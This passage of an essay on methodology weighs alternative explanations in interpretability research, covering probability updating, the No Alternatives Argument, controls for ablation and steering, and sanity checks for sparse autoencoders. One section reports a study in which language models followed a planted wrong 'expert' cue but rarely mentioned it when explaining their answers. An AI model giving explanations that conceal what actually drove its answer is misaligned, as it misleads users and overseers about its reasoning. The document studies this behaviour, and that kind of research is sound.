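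The philosopher John Earman distinguished two ways of making room for N. The first is to "shave off" its probability from C. If N gets 0.2, C drops to 0.18, and H and S stay the same. This is simple and fits the idea of C as a reserve for future explanations. But the reserve shrinks with each new explanation, so the next one can get at most 0.18, however good it is. Meanwhile, H stays at 0.57 no matter how many rivals are proposed. Earman was dissatisfied with shaving off for this reason, and because it poorly describes scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory changes how people see the old ones.

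Earman's other option is to reset all the probabilities. The researcher might ask what they would have believed at the start if they had known about N. Suppose the answer is 0.2 for H, 0.3 for S, 0.3 for N and 0.2 for C. If N makes the control's failure as probable as H does, the same calculation as before now gives

H: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

S: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015

N: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

C: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

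The products add up to 0.645, so the final probabilities are 0.28 for H, 0.02 for S, 0.42 for N and 0.28 for C. The evidence is the same as under shaving off, but H has half the probability it had there.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a more constrained rule that keeps the probability ratios among the old hypotheses fixed when a new one is added, so H would keep its odds of about 11 to 1 over S. They represent C with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In this they follow the philosopher Abner Shimony, who had suggested that C should not get a number.

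Shaving off is reasonable if the researcher had something like N in mind when setting aside probability for C. I suspect this is rare in interpretability, and that H often starts high only because nobody has thought of N. In that case, resetting is more honest. Ruhmkorff adds that finding a new rival may be a reason to raise the probability of C, since it shows that the earlier search was incomplete.

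Once someone has stated N, researchers can also test it against H. Removing the 18 neurons should impair answers to two-step questions about *Hamlet* as well if N is true, but not if H is true. Turning part of C into a definite hypothesis is therefore useful however one assigns the probabilities.

### The No Alternatives Argument

Physicists were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, decades before anyone detected it, because they knew of no other way to make particle physics consistent. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) asks whether this reasoning is legitimate. If it is, then a failed search for rivals is evidence against C, the set of explanations nobody has considered, even though nobody can say what those explanations are.

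Their model has four variables.

- T is the proposition that H is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.
- Y is the number of alternatives to H that satisfy the theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
- D is the difficulty of finding an alternative, which includes the skill and resources of the people looking.
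- F_A is the observation that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one. (It is different from F, the failure of a control.)

H does not predict whether scientists will find a rival, so F_A cannot support H in the usual way. F_A is instead connected to H through Y, the number of alternatives. If there are few alternatives, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right. The argument needs five assumptions.

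- A1: For anyone who already knows Y, learning F_A makes no difference to the probability of T.
- A2: D is independent of Y.
- A3: More alternatives never make a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
- A4: More alternatives never make T more probable.
- A5: There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller one makes T strictly more probable and, at some level of difficulty, a failed search strictly more probable.

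From these the authors prove that P(T | F_A) is greater than P(T). To see why, let y_k be the probability that there are k alternatives. Let t_k be the probability of T in that case, and f_k the probability of a failed search, averaged over the levels of difficulty. Then

P(T and F_A) − P(T) P(F_A) = the sum, over all pairs with i < k, of y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k).

A4 ensures that t_i − t_k is never negative, and A3 does the same for f_i − f_k. A5 makes at least one term positive, so the whole sum is positive and F_A confirms T. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as one is not certain that there are.

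The theorem gives no minimum size for the increase. In a post for their publisher's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger warn that it may be substantial or negligible. One reason, according to their paper, is that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for current science, and it may support that conclusion more strongly than it supports H.

Assumption A2 is doubtful in many fields, since a problem with many possible solutions may also be harder or easier than most. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that does not require A2.

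van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* raises a more basic objection, that the proof begs the question. A4 and A5 assume that the probability of H depends on how many rivals it has. Dawid and his co-authors defend this by pointing out that scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the true theory, so they are more likely to have picked it if there are fewer to choose from. Van Basshuysen replies that this treats the scientists' choice of H as evidence for H, which is the kind of non-empirical evidence the proof was supposed to justify. Giving every candidate an equal probability instead makes little sense when scientists have reasons to believe H and know nothing about the others.

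Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.1. A background assumption is true under the first five and false under the rest. Ruling out the first hypothesis lowers the probability of the background assumption from 0.5 to 0.44. He thinks a rational person should treat this drop as further evidence against the second to fifth hypotheses, which would leave each at about 0.099, below its original 0.1. But the drop comes from ruling out the first hypothesis, so this counts the same information twice. Ordinary updating raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses to about 0.11.

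The charge of begging the question is more serious, but it matters mainly to someone who denies that the number of rivals is relevant to H. Anyone who would raise C on learning that a hundred other mechanisms fit the data already accepts something like A4. Van Basshuysen is also right that besides the number of rivals, it matters which ones are missing and why.

### One team and a whole field

Suppose one team proposes H for the riddle, tests it against 18 random neurons, and stops. Nobody has found a rival explanation, but that would also be true if many groups had spent years trying to explain the same results differently and failed.

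To compare them, assume that S has been ruled out and that the other explanations that fit are either few (probability 0.3) or many (probability 0.7). Suppose H is right with probability 0.8 if there are few and 0.2 if there are many. H then starts with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and C with 0.62. These numbers are invented.

| | One team, one shortcut | Long search, tractable problem | Long search, possibly too hard |
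|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of finding no rival if few exist | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Probability of finding no rival if many exist | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| H after finding no rival | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| C after finding no rival | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The single team would probably have found nothing either way, so its failure raises the probability of H by only one point. The failure of the long search raises it by 30 points if the problem is tractable. The last column assumes a 0.4 probability that the problem is beyond current methods, in which case the search would find nothing however many rivals there were. The failed search then raises the probability of H by only 10 points, and raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 0.40 to 0.66. Dawid and his co-authors warned about this outcome.

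The single team barely satisfies A5, because testing one explanation it already knew about is not the same as looking for new ones. If it had no chance of finding another rival, finding none is no evidence. The team may also violate A1. If it stopped looking because the results for H were good, the absence of a rival partly reflects those results, and counting both would count the same evidence twice.

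The long search does better on A5, but A2 remains a problem. A large model with many redundant parts probably allows more explanations and is also harder to search. Suppose the problem is too hard with probability 0.2 if there are few rival explanations and 0.7 if there are many. The long search then raises the probability of H only to 0.41. Herzberg's theorem doesn't fix this. In this example, a failed search supports H only if failure is more probable with few rivals than with many, and a strong enough link between difficulty and the number of rivals would reverse that.

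A4 can fail too. Interpretability researchers mostly look for explanations short enough for a person to understand. If they search for years and find no short explanation except H, the reason may be that the behaviour has no short explanation, in which case H is wrong as well.

A search that finds no rival to H gives H much support only if it had a good chance of finding one that existed. Besides testing the shortcuts that H's supporters listed, searchers would have to try to reproduce all the published results with other components, or with the same components doing something else. It would help if some of them stood to gain money and credit from succeeding. Ruhmkorff mentions funding for unpopular views as one reason to think a community would have found a rival if one existed.

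Researchers could also measure how good a search method is. They might train 50 small networks in which a second mechanism is known to produce the behaviour, and see how often the method finds it. If it succeeds in 40, the probability of missing such a mechanism is about 0.2. If the method also finds nothing in 95 percent of networks that lack one, a failed search multiplies the odds that there is no such mechanism by 0.95 / 0.2, or nearly 5. That figure would apply only to mechanisms like the planted ones, and a large model might be much harder to search than the small networks.

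The track record of similar explanations is also evidence. Dawid and his co-authors suggest using past theories from the same research programme to estimate how many alternatives a new theory is likely to have. For the riddle, researchers would take a fair sample of earlier explanations reached by removing neurons, including those that held up, and count how many later turned out to have a serious rival.

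Even a good search for rival explanations may support only a weaker claim than H. Physicists in the 1980s were confident that some version of the Higgs mechanism was right but did not particularly trust any specific model of it. In the riddle, a long search that finds no rivals might likewise make it probable that the model stores information about *The Lion King* in those layers, but not that it does so in these 18 neurons.

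## Controls for ablation and steering, and what each rules out

Even the modest claim that certain neurons matter for questions about *The Lion King* requires ruling out some uninteresting explanations. The intervention might have been so large that any change of that size would have altered the answer. Or the method for choosing neurons or directions might pick influential ones regardless of what information they carry. Researchers commonly use six controls to test for such explanations. Each control keeps some features of the real intervention and changes the rest, so it can rule out only explanations that rely on the features it keeps.

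| Control | Shortcut it can exclude | A shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons, heads or directions | Any edit of this kind changes the behaviour | The chosen parts are more active, or the edit is larger |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size does | The chosen direction disrupts the output more than most |
| Random direction matched to the activations' covariance | Any push along directions in which activations usually vary does | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels |
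| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting procedure alone produces the effect | The effect comes from something that goes along with the label |
| Activations from other inputs | The model needs these parts to be active, whatever the input | Foreign values confuse the model, whatever they carry |
| Random direction matched on total disruption | Any push that alters the output this much does | The effect comes from a surface feature, such as the letter of an answer |

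The covariance of a set of activations describes how much they vary in each direction. Shuffling labels means scrambling which example belongs to which category, then refitting the direction in the same way. Shuffled labels and activations from other inputs are content-matched controls, which keep the form and typical size of a direction or activation but are meant to remove the specific information it supposedly carries.

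### Random parts

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for attention heads that affect how a small model, Pythia-410M, responds to evidence. They selected eight heads using artificial yes/no prompts made of repeated symbols, then tested them on a task in ordinary English. In this task, sixteen short reports each support one of two states, and the model must say whether one state has more support than the other. Zeroing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8 points.

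This is good evidence against the shortcut that removing any eight heads from those layers would have the same effect. But the result would look the same if the model needed the selected heads for any yes/no question, whether or not it involved weighing evidence. Li and colleagues warn that the effect of removing heads can reflect mere disruption.

They therefore added a second test on the symbol prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs with average outputs from prompts in which the other symbol was more common, and checked whether the model's preference between two words moved as far as it does when the symbols really change. For one ordering of the symbols, a single head was enough. Zeroing it removed 91 percent of the effect of changing the symbols, compared with 2 percent for random heads, and replacing its output with the average reproduced the effect to within 3 percent. Generic damage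 could explain the zeroing result, but would be unlikely to move the preference by the right amount in both directions.

### Zero ablation and resampling

Zero ablation tests whether the model needs a neuron's signal at all, while resampling tests whether the signal carries information about this particular input. To see the difference, split a neuron's activation on question x into a constant level b, which is the same for every question, and a part s(x) that varies. Suppose that the model's preference for the right answer changes in proportion to the activation, with weight w. The preference then falls by

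zero ablation: w × (b + s(x))

resampling from question y: w × (s(x) − s(y)).

The constant level cancels in the second line, so resampling has little effect on a neuron that is about equally active on every question.

Yavuz found a group of neurons like this in Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the model's logit (the raw score from which it computes a probability) for the right letter minus its logit for the wrong one. To choose the neurons, Yavuz zeroed every neuron in two layers, one at a time, and took the six with the largest effects plus the next six according to a gradient-based estimate.

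Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. The group also passed several other checks:

- Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the group, and the effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects (R² = 0.99).
- The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings, with correlations between 0.96 and 1.00.
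- On ten new questions, which had played no part in choosing the neurons, zeroing the same 12 cut the margin by 24 percent.

These neurons do not appear to hold the model's knowledge of capitals. When Yavuz gave them their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by no more than about 1 percent, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Average values from other questions had no effect either.

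This is because the activations, typically 2.53 in size, typically differed from their average over the other questions by only 0.12, or about 5 percent. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, replacing a value with the average should shift the margin by about 5 percent of 27 percent, or a little over 1 percent, in either direction. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. The model's answers evidently depend on these neurons being active, but there is no sign that the neurons carry information about Paris.

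A null result from the random neurons supports H, but a null result from resampling counts against it. If the neurons carried information about which city is the capital, values from a question about another country should have led the model to a wrong answer. An explanation on which the neurons supply a steady background signal predicts no effect. Unlike the random neurons, resampling can therefore distinguish H from an explanation that H's supporters may not have considered.

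The source of the replacement values limits what resampling can show. All of Yavuz's values came from capital questions in the same format, so the neurons might still carry information those questions share, such as that the answer should be a letter. Taking values from arithmetic questions with lettered options would help test whether the signal is related to geography. A large effect would also be inconclusive, because values from another question may fit badly with the rest of the model's activity.

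### Steering directions of equal length and equal disruption

The usual control for steering, used in *Steering the Language Axis*, is a random direction of equal length, which rules out the length of the push as an explanation. But two pushes of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, and a steering direction can have its intended effect while also disrupting the model. With strong steering toward Chinese, the Qwen model in that study reasoned in Chinese on all 200 questions of a science test but never gave a valid final answer.

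A stricter control matches the disruption. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, measure disruption on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour, by how far the steering shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small push of length c along a direction v, the divergence κ is approximately

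κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for the steering direction as for a random one, pushes of equal length disrupt the model four times as much along the steering direction. Halving the push along the steering direction would make them equal. The change in the behaviour score s is then approximately

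Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv),

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Once κ is the same for every direction, a direction does better only by moving the score more for a given amount of disruption.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, using contrastive activation addition. This method takes the average activation on examples that show a behaviour and subtracts the average on matched examples that show the opposite. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The three controls were random directions of equal length, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and random directions matched on disruption, and all had average effects close to zero. This is strong evidence against generic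 disruption as the explanation, though Raj cautions that the direction need not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

Random directions are not always neutral. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared the steering direction with 320 random directions at equal disruption. The steering direction moved the score by 4.23, more than any random direction did. But the random directions also moved it the same way, by 1.12 on average. They produced 26.5 percent of the effect without any information about sycophancy.

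The difference from Raj's result may come partly from averaging. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, and counted any change in the intended direction as a gain. If random steering makes a model slightly more sycophantic, that counts as a gain when the aim is to raise sycophancy and as a loss when the aim is to lower it, and the two cancel. A control can therefore average zero over both aims and still contribute to the effect measured for each.

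In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered stories written by OLMo-3.1-32B and found that a random direction also had an effect. They took their steering direction from a classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether the next event in a story will change a relationship between characters. At the second-highest strength they tried, steering toward such events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. The random direction also lowered the share at this strength, so comparing the steered stories only with unsteered ones would tend to understate the upward effect and overstate the downward one. Steering toward these events still produced a higher share than the random direction did, and steering away produced a lower one, but the study tested only one random direction.

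In a pilot with a Gemma model, steering *either* way along the equivalent direction reduced the share of these events at higher strengths, and many of the stories became incoherent. A researcher who had tried only to reduce the events might have reported a success. Steering both ways is therefore a useful check on its own, since disruption is unlikely to raise a score when steering one way and lower it when steering the other.

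It still doesn't show what the direction represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the steering directions from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they kept the directions fixed and relabelled the answers, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering with the original C direction should now favour A if the direction represents "expected", but should still favour C if it represents the letter.

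The directions mostly followed the letters. With the original labels, steering moved the models' preference by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. With the new labels, it moved the preference by 3.00 if one scores it by the original letters, and by −0.33 if one scores it by meaning. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the average effect of random directions of equal length from all these figures. Their control had excluded disruption, but a researcher who took the remaining effect as evidence of social understanding would have been largely wrong. Shuffling the labels would probably not have exposed the mistake, since it breaks the direction's link with the letter and with the meaning at the same time. (The problem is not universal. On a different dataset, of moral judgements about everyday actions, steering followed the meaning more than the letter.)

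### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) contains the most detailed use of a shuffled-label control. It studies how a language model explains an answer it has already given. The model might draw on whatever produced the answer, or it might make up a plausible story from the answer alone.

Eftekharizadeh gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which the models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it, they rarely mentioned the expert. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 1.75 percent of explanations, Llama-3.2-3B in 0.43 percent and Qwen3-8B in 6.43 percent.

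A model that doesn't mention the expert may still be using the cue, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside. The general rule for each test was to compare an intervention on the cue's identity with a matched null, an intervention that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about which option the cue named:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0).

Here Δ is the measured effect, I_C is the intervention on the cue, and I_0 is its matched null. This quantity is the positive residual again, with a control designed to remove one specific piece of information.

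In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B answered the question into the run in which it explained the answer. This moved the start of the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the option named in the cue. But activations from a run whose cue named a different option moved it by 0.189. Much of the movement came from misaligning the two prompts, which put activations in the wrong places. With the alignment corrected, the part of the effect that depended on which option the cue named was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

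Another test was meant to find a few components that carried most of the cue's influence on the explanation. In one version, a single component chosen at random reproduced 104 percent of the full effect.

For the main test, Eftekharizadeh used the change in activations when the cue named one option instead of another to fit a direction for each pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted model predicted about 95 percent of this variation on questions left out of the fitting, so the activations did contain information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the activation along the direction and measured how far the explanation's first word shifted toward what it would have been with the other cue.

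Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28 percent of the effect of actually changing the cue. This is tiny, but the 95 percent interval, from 0.0022 to 0.0035, excluded zero. Eftekharizadeh compared it with two nulls, drawing each three times. Random directions matched to the activations' covariance gave effects between −0.0010 and −0.0003, all below the cue direction's effect. Directions fitted to shuffled labels gave 0.0017 to 0.0022, which is 61 to 76 percent of the cue direction's effect. Erasing them changed the activations by about as much as erasing the cue direction did, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference in effect.

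With only the covariance-matched control, the study would have appeared to find a specific effect of about 0.0035. Against shuffled labels, the difference was between 0.0007 and 0.0011. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that an effect would count as specific only if a null reproduced clearly less than half of it, so this result failed. Still, the remaining difference was distinguishable from zero in two of the three draws, so some of the effect may be specific to the cue.

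Another reason for caution is that shuffling labels may not remove all the information. Luo and colleagues tested a similar control for their sycophancy direction. They took the same pairs of examples, reversed some at random, and averaged the differences again. A quarter of the 320 resulting directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Only four matched or beat the real direction's effect, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. These four were enough for the real direction to fail the study's strict statistical test.

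To see how the overlap arises, let d₁, …, dₙ be the differences between the activations in each pair, and u the direction of their average. After random reversals, the component of the new average along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ · u) / √n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The length of the new average is about rms(‖dᵢ‖) / √n. Dividing one by the other gives the typical size of the cosine:

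A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

The √n cancels, so collecting more pairs does not remove the overlap. For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for the random directions.

Across all of Luo and colleagues' control directions, even those that overlapped modestly with the real direction, with a cosine of about 0.3, produced 73 percent of its effect on average. Eftekharizadeh shuffled differently, relabelling the options separately for each question, but also refitted directions to the original changes in activation. If those directions overlapped with the real one, part of the 61 to 76 percent could come from cue information that survived the shuffling. Measuring the cosines would help to settle this and needs no further runs of the model. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting them whenever a control reuses the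 original data.

Random directions tend to be too easy to beat because they keep almost none of the tested direction's properties, so it can beat them for reasons unrelated to its label. Shuffled-label directions may keep some of the information under test, which tends to make them too hard to beat. The evidence for a label is good if the direction beats both controls, but the label remains in doubt if the direction beats only the random ones.

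### The result that passed, and results that did not

Eftekharizadeh later applied the same rules to a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, and one test passed. This test replaced the part of the activation along the cue direction with the value it would have had if the cue had named the other option, rather than erasing it. The effect was 0.00047, and its interval, from 0.00020 to 0.00075, excluded zero. Shuffled-label directions reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of the effect, and covariance-matched directions reproduced at most 4 percent.

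However, the cue direction's edit was roughly three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones. All the directions had the same length, but replacing a value changes an activation only by the difference between the old and new values along that direction. That difference was larger along the cue direction because that direction was fitted to the cue.

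The paper's figures allow a rough correction for edit size. The shuffled-label edits were typically 36 to 39 percent as large as the cue edits. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, full-size shuffled-label edits would have reproduced between 42 percent (0.16 / 0.385) and 65 percent (0.23 / 0.355) of the effect. The limit was 50 percent, so the test might well have failed with edits of equal size. But the cue edits were larger partly because the direction carries information about the cue, so this correction may be too harsh. A new experiment with edits of equal size would give much better evidence than this estimate.

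The design had a second confound. The model always had to explain the same answer, so changing which option the expert named in the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. The effect might depend on this agreement rather than on which option the expert named.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from these experiments that we should accept a claim only if it beats its control, the edits are comparable, and the experiment varies the right thing. If the control reproduces the effect, the claim is "not established" rather than refuted, because each test covered only particular edits at particular places in the model. The model might carry the cue's influence in another layer, across several token positions, or in a form that no single direction captures.

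This rule is sensible for a broad claim such as "the explanation uses the cue", which could be true in many ways, but too lenient for a specific one. Suppose H is that a particular direction in a particular layer carries the cue's influence on the explanation. If a null of the same kind with no information about the cue does just as well, H has lost much of its support. Researchers who then fall back on a broader claim should give it less credit, because it fits more results.

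### Effects that do not add up

Every comparison so far either subtracts the control's effect from the real intervention's effect or takes the ratio of the two. If the effects of lost information and generic disruption aren't additive, the subtraction gives the effect of losing the information in a model that is already disrupted.

An invented model with two pathways to the right answer shows how this goes wrong. Pathway 1, the proposed circuit, contributes 5 points of preference for that answer, and pathway 2 contributes 4. Removing pathway 1 also causes generic disruption that weakens pathway 2 by 3 points. The control causes the same disruption without removing pathway 1. In one version of the model the contributions add up, and in the other the stronger pathway alone determines the answer.

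| | Contributions add up | Stronger pathway decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preference in the untouched model | 9 | 5 |
| Effect of losing pathway 1 alone | 5 | 1 |
| Effect of the disruption alone (control) | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of both | 8 | 4 |
| Effect of both minus the control's effect | 5 | 4 |

In the first version, subtraction gives the correct figure of 5. In the second, the disruption has damaged the backup, so subtraction gives 4 even though removing pathway 1 alone has an effect of only 1. Subtraction can also underestimate the effect. If the disruption instead weakens pathway 1 by 3 points, the control leaves pathways of 2 and 4 and so has an effect of 1. Removing pathway 1 altogether also has an effect of 1, so the difference is zero. A researcher would conclude that pathway 1 does nothing special, even though it determines the answer in the untouched model.

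Luo and colleagues' figures suggest that real effects don't simply add up either. If the steering effect of 4.23 consisted of 1.12 points of generic disruption and 3.11 points specific to the direction, reversing the direction should have given about −2.0 (−3.11 + 1.12). It gave −3.9. Either the specific part is much stronger in reverse, or the disruption from random directions isn't a separate component that can be subtracted.

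Language models do have backup pathways that can compensate for ablated components, a behavior known as self-repair. Yavuz cites two well-known examples. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people a sentence refers to, and found backup attention heads that take over when the main heads are ablated. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer, later layers compensated for some of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect.

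Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. In the second version of the model above, the model loses 1 point out of 5 when pathway 1 is removed, because pathway 2 takes over. Subtracting a control cannot correct for this, since removing random components triggers little self-repair. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't show that the component does nothing in the untouched model. Conversely, ablating a component may have a large effect because the model has no backup for it.

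Components whose effects add up within a group can still interact with the rest of the model. The effects of Yavuz's 12 neurons added up almost perfectly, but Yavuz tested them only with each other. The direct check is to ablate the proposed components, the control components, and then both together. If the joint effect is close to the sum of the separate ones, there is some reason to trust the subtraction, at least for those components. This result does not rule out backups elsewhere.

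Patching can sometimes reveal a pathway's effect that a backup hides when the pathway is removed. Suppose pathway 1 is patched with information that favours the wrong answer by 5 points, while pathway 2 still favours the right one by 4. If the stronger pathway determines the model's preference, that preference changes from 5 to −5, a drop of 10 points, compared with only 1 point when pathway 1 was removed.

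Li and colleagues used both ablation and patching partly because, as they note, other components can preserve an effect after ablation. For one ordering of their symbols, zeroing the 12 selected heads removed 66 percent of the effect of changing the symbols. Patching the same heads with outputs from the opposite prompts came within 24 percent of reproducing the full effect. The gap between the two results is small, and backup components are only one possible reason for it.

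## When the cheap alternative succeeds

If few people expected a control to reproduce the effect, its success lowers the probability of the favoured explanation, H, by more than its failure would have raised it. But success does not prove that the shortcut, S, is right. Suppose someone removes 18 neurons that are as active on the Pride Lands riddle as the "Lion King" group is, and the answer again changes from "Scar" to "Simba". This result has three possible interpretations.

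- S may be the whole explanation, because removing that much activity from those layers spoils any two-step answer. In that case, removing the "Lion King" neurons should do as much damage to questions about *Hamlet* as to questions about *The Lion King*.
- Both explanations may be partly true. Removing the "Lion King" neurons should then damage both sets of questions, but questions about *The Lion King* more.
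- The measurement may be unable to tell the explanations apart. If both removals push the probability of "Scar" almost to zero, there is no room for a difference to show. Removing fewer neurons or measuring something else might reveal one.

It makes sense to check the measurement first, because one that can't separate H from S also can't show whether both are at work. This problem has come up repeatedly in research on sparse autoencoders.

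### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The idea behind it, called superposition, is that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. The SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds the features back together:

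x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

Here x is the activation vector, zⱼ is the activity of feature j (usually zero), dⱼ is its direction, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so that the sum approximates x with few active features. Researchers hope that these features are the concepts the model itself uses, and that claim is H in this case.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. One baseline had fixed random feature directions and could learn only its encoder. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on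 2,304-dimensional activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

The partly random SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on three standard measures:

- For interpretability, one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87, where guessing would give 0.50.
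- For probing, a simple classifier has to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single feature. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69, and guessing would again give 0.50.
- For causal editing, the experimenter copies feature values from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.73.

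These figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline came this close on all of them. Averages over three training runs for one SAE design show the differences. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
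| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

If one shortcut matches H on probing and another matches it on editing, they challenge H less than a single shortcut that matches it on both. The fully trained SAE did well on every test, which suggests that training its directions and encoder helped.

Some of the gaps are also hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly evaluated one unchanged SAE and concluded that two single probing scores have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, and two interpretability scores by about 0.016. By that standard, a probing gap of 0.03 could be noise, while an interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real but small. Across all their models and layers, Korznikov and colleagues found that the fully trained SAE did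 significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Many of the gaps are therefore real, even if they are small enough for the scores to be called "nearly matched".

Another problem with the editing score is that it averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 by succeeding only at the second. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one baseline had an explained variance of 0.000 and did no better than chance at probing. It still averaged 0.485 on editing over three training runs, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The 0.554 for fixed random directions therefore shows little editing success, even though it is about three quarters of the full score.

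The baseline that did match on editing scored 0.728, well above that floor, but it is the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting point. This rules out a close match, but training could still have turned many of the directions a good part of the way toward true features. This baseline may therefore retain some of what it was supposed to remove, as did the shuffled-label directions that overlapped with the real one.

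Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum possible overlap from 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These modest drops suggest that scoring well on these measures doesn't require accurate directions, but they don't show that random directions are enough. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder learns to choose useful combinations of nearly random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. An easy way to look for a mixture of both explanations would be to subtract the starting point from each direction and check whether the remainder resembles the features of a fully trained SAE.

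Random directions do not always perform as well as SAE features. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used SAE features to audit a language model's predictions about clinical trials, and the SAE features scored higher than an equal number of random directions. However, those random directions had no trained encoder, so they were easier to beat than the baselines above.

Defenders of SAEs have also argued that critics test them on the wrong tasks. According to *Position* (2025), the negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts, whereas SAEs are promising for discovering unknown ones. This is a fair reply to studies in which simpler methods beat SAEs at probing or steering, but it is less helpful against the random baselines, because some of their features also had sensible descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Someone looking for unknown concepts has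 no list to check the results against, so they depend even more on a measure that can separate real features from accidental ones.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. That seems right, given how little some of the measures can show.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

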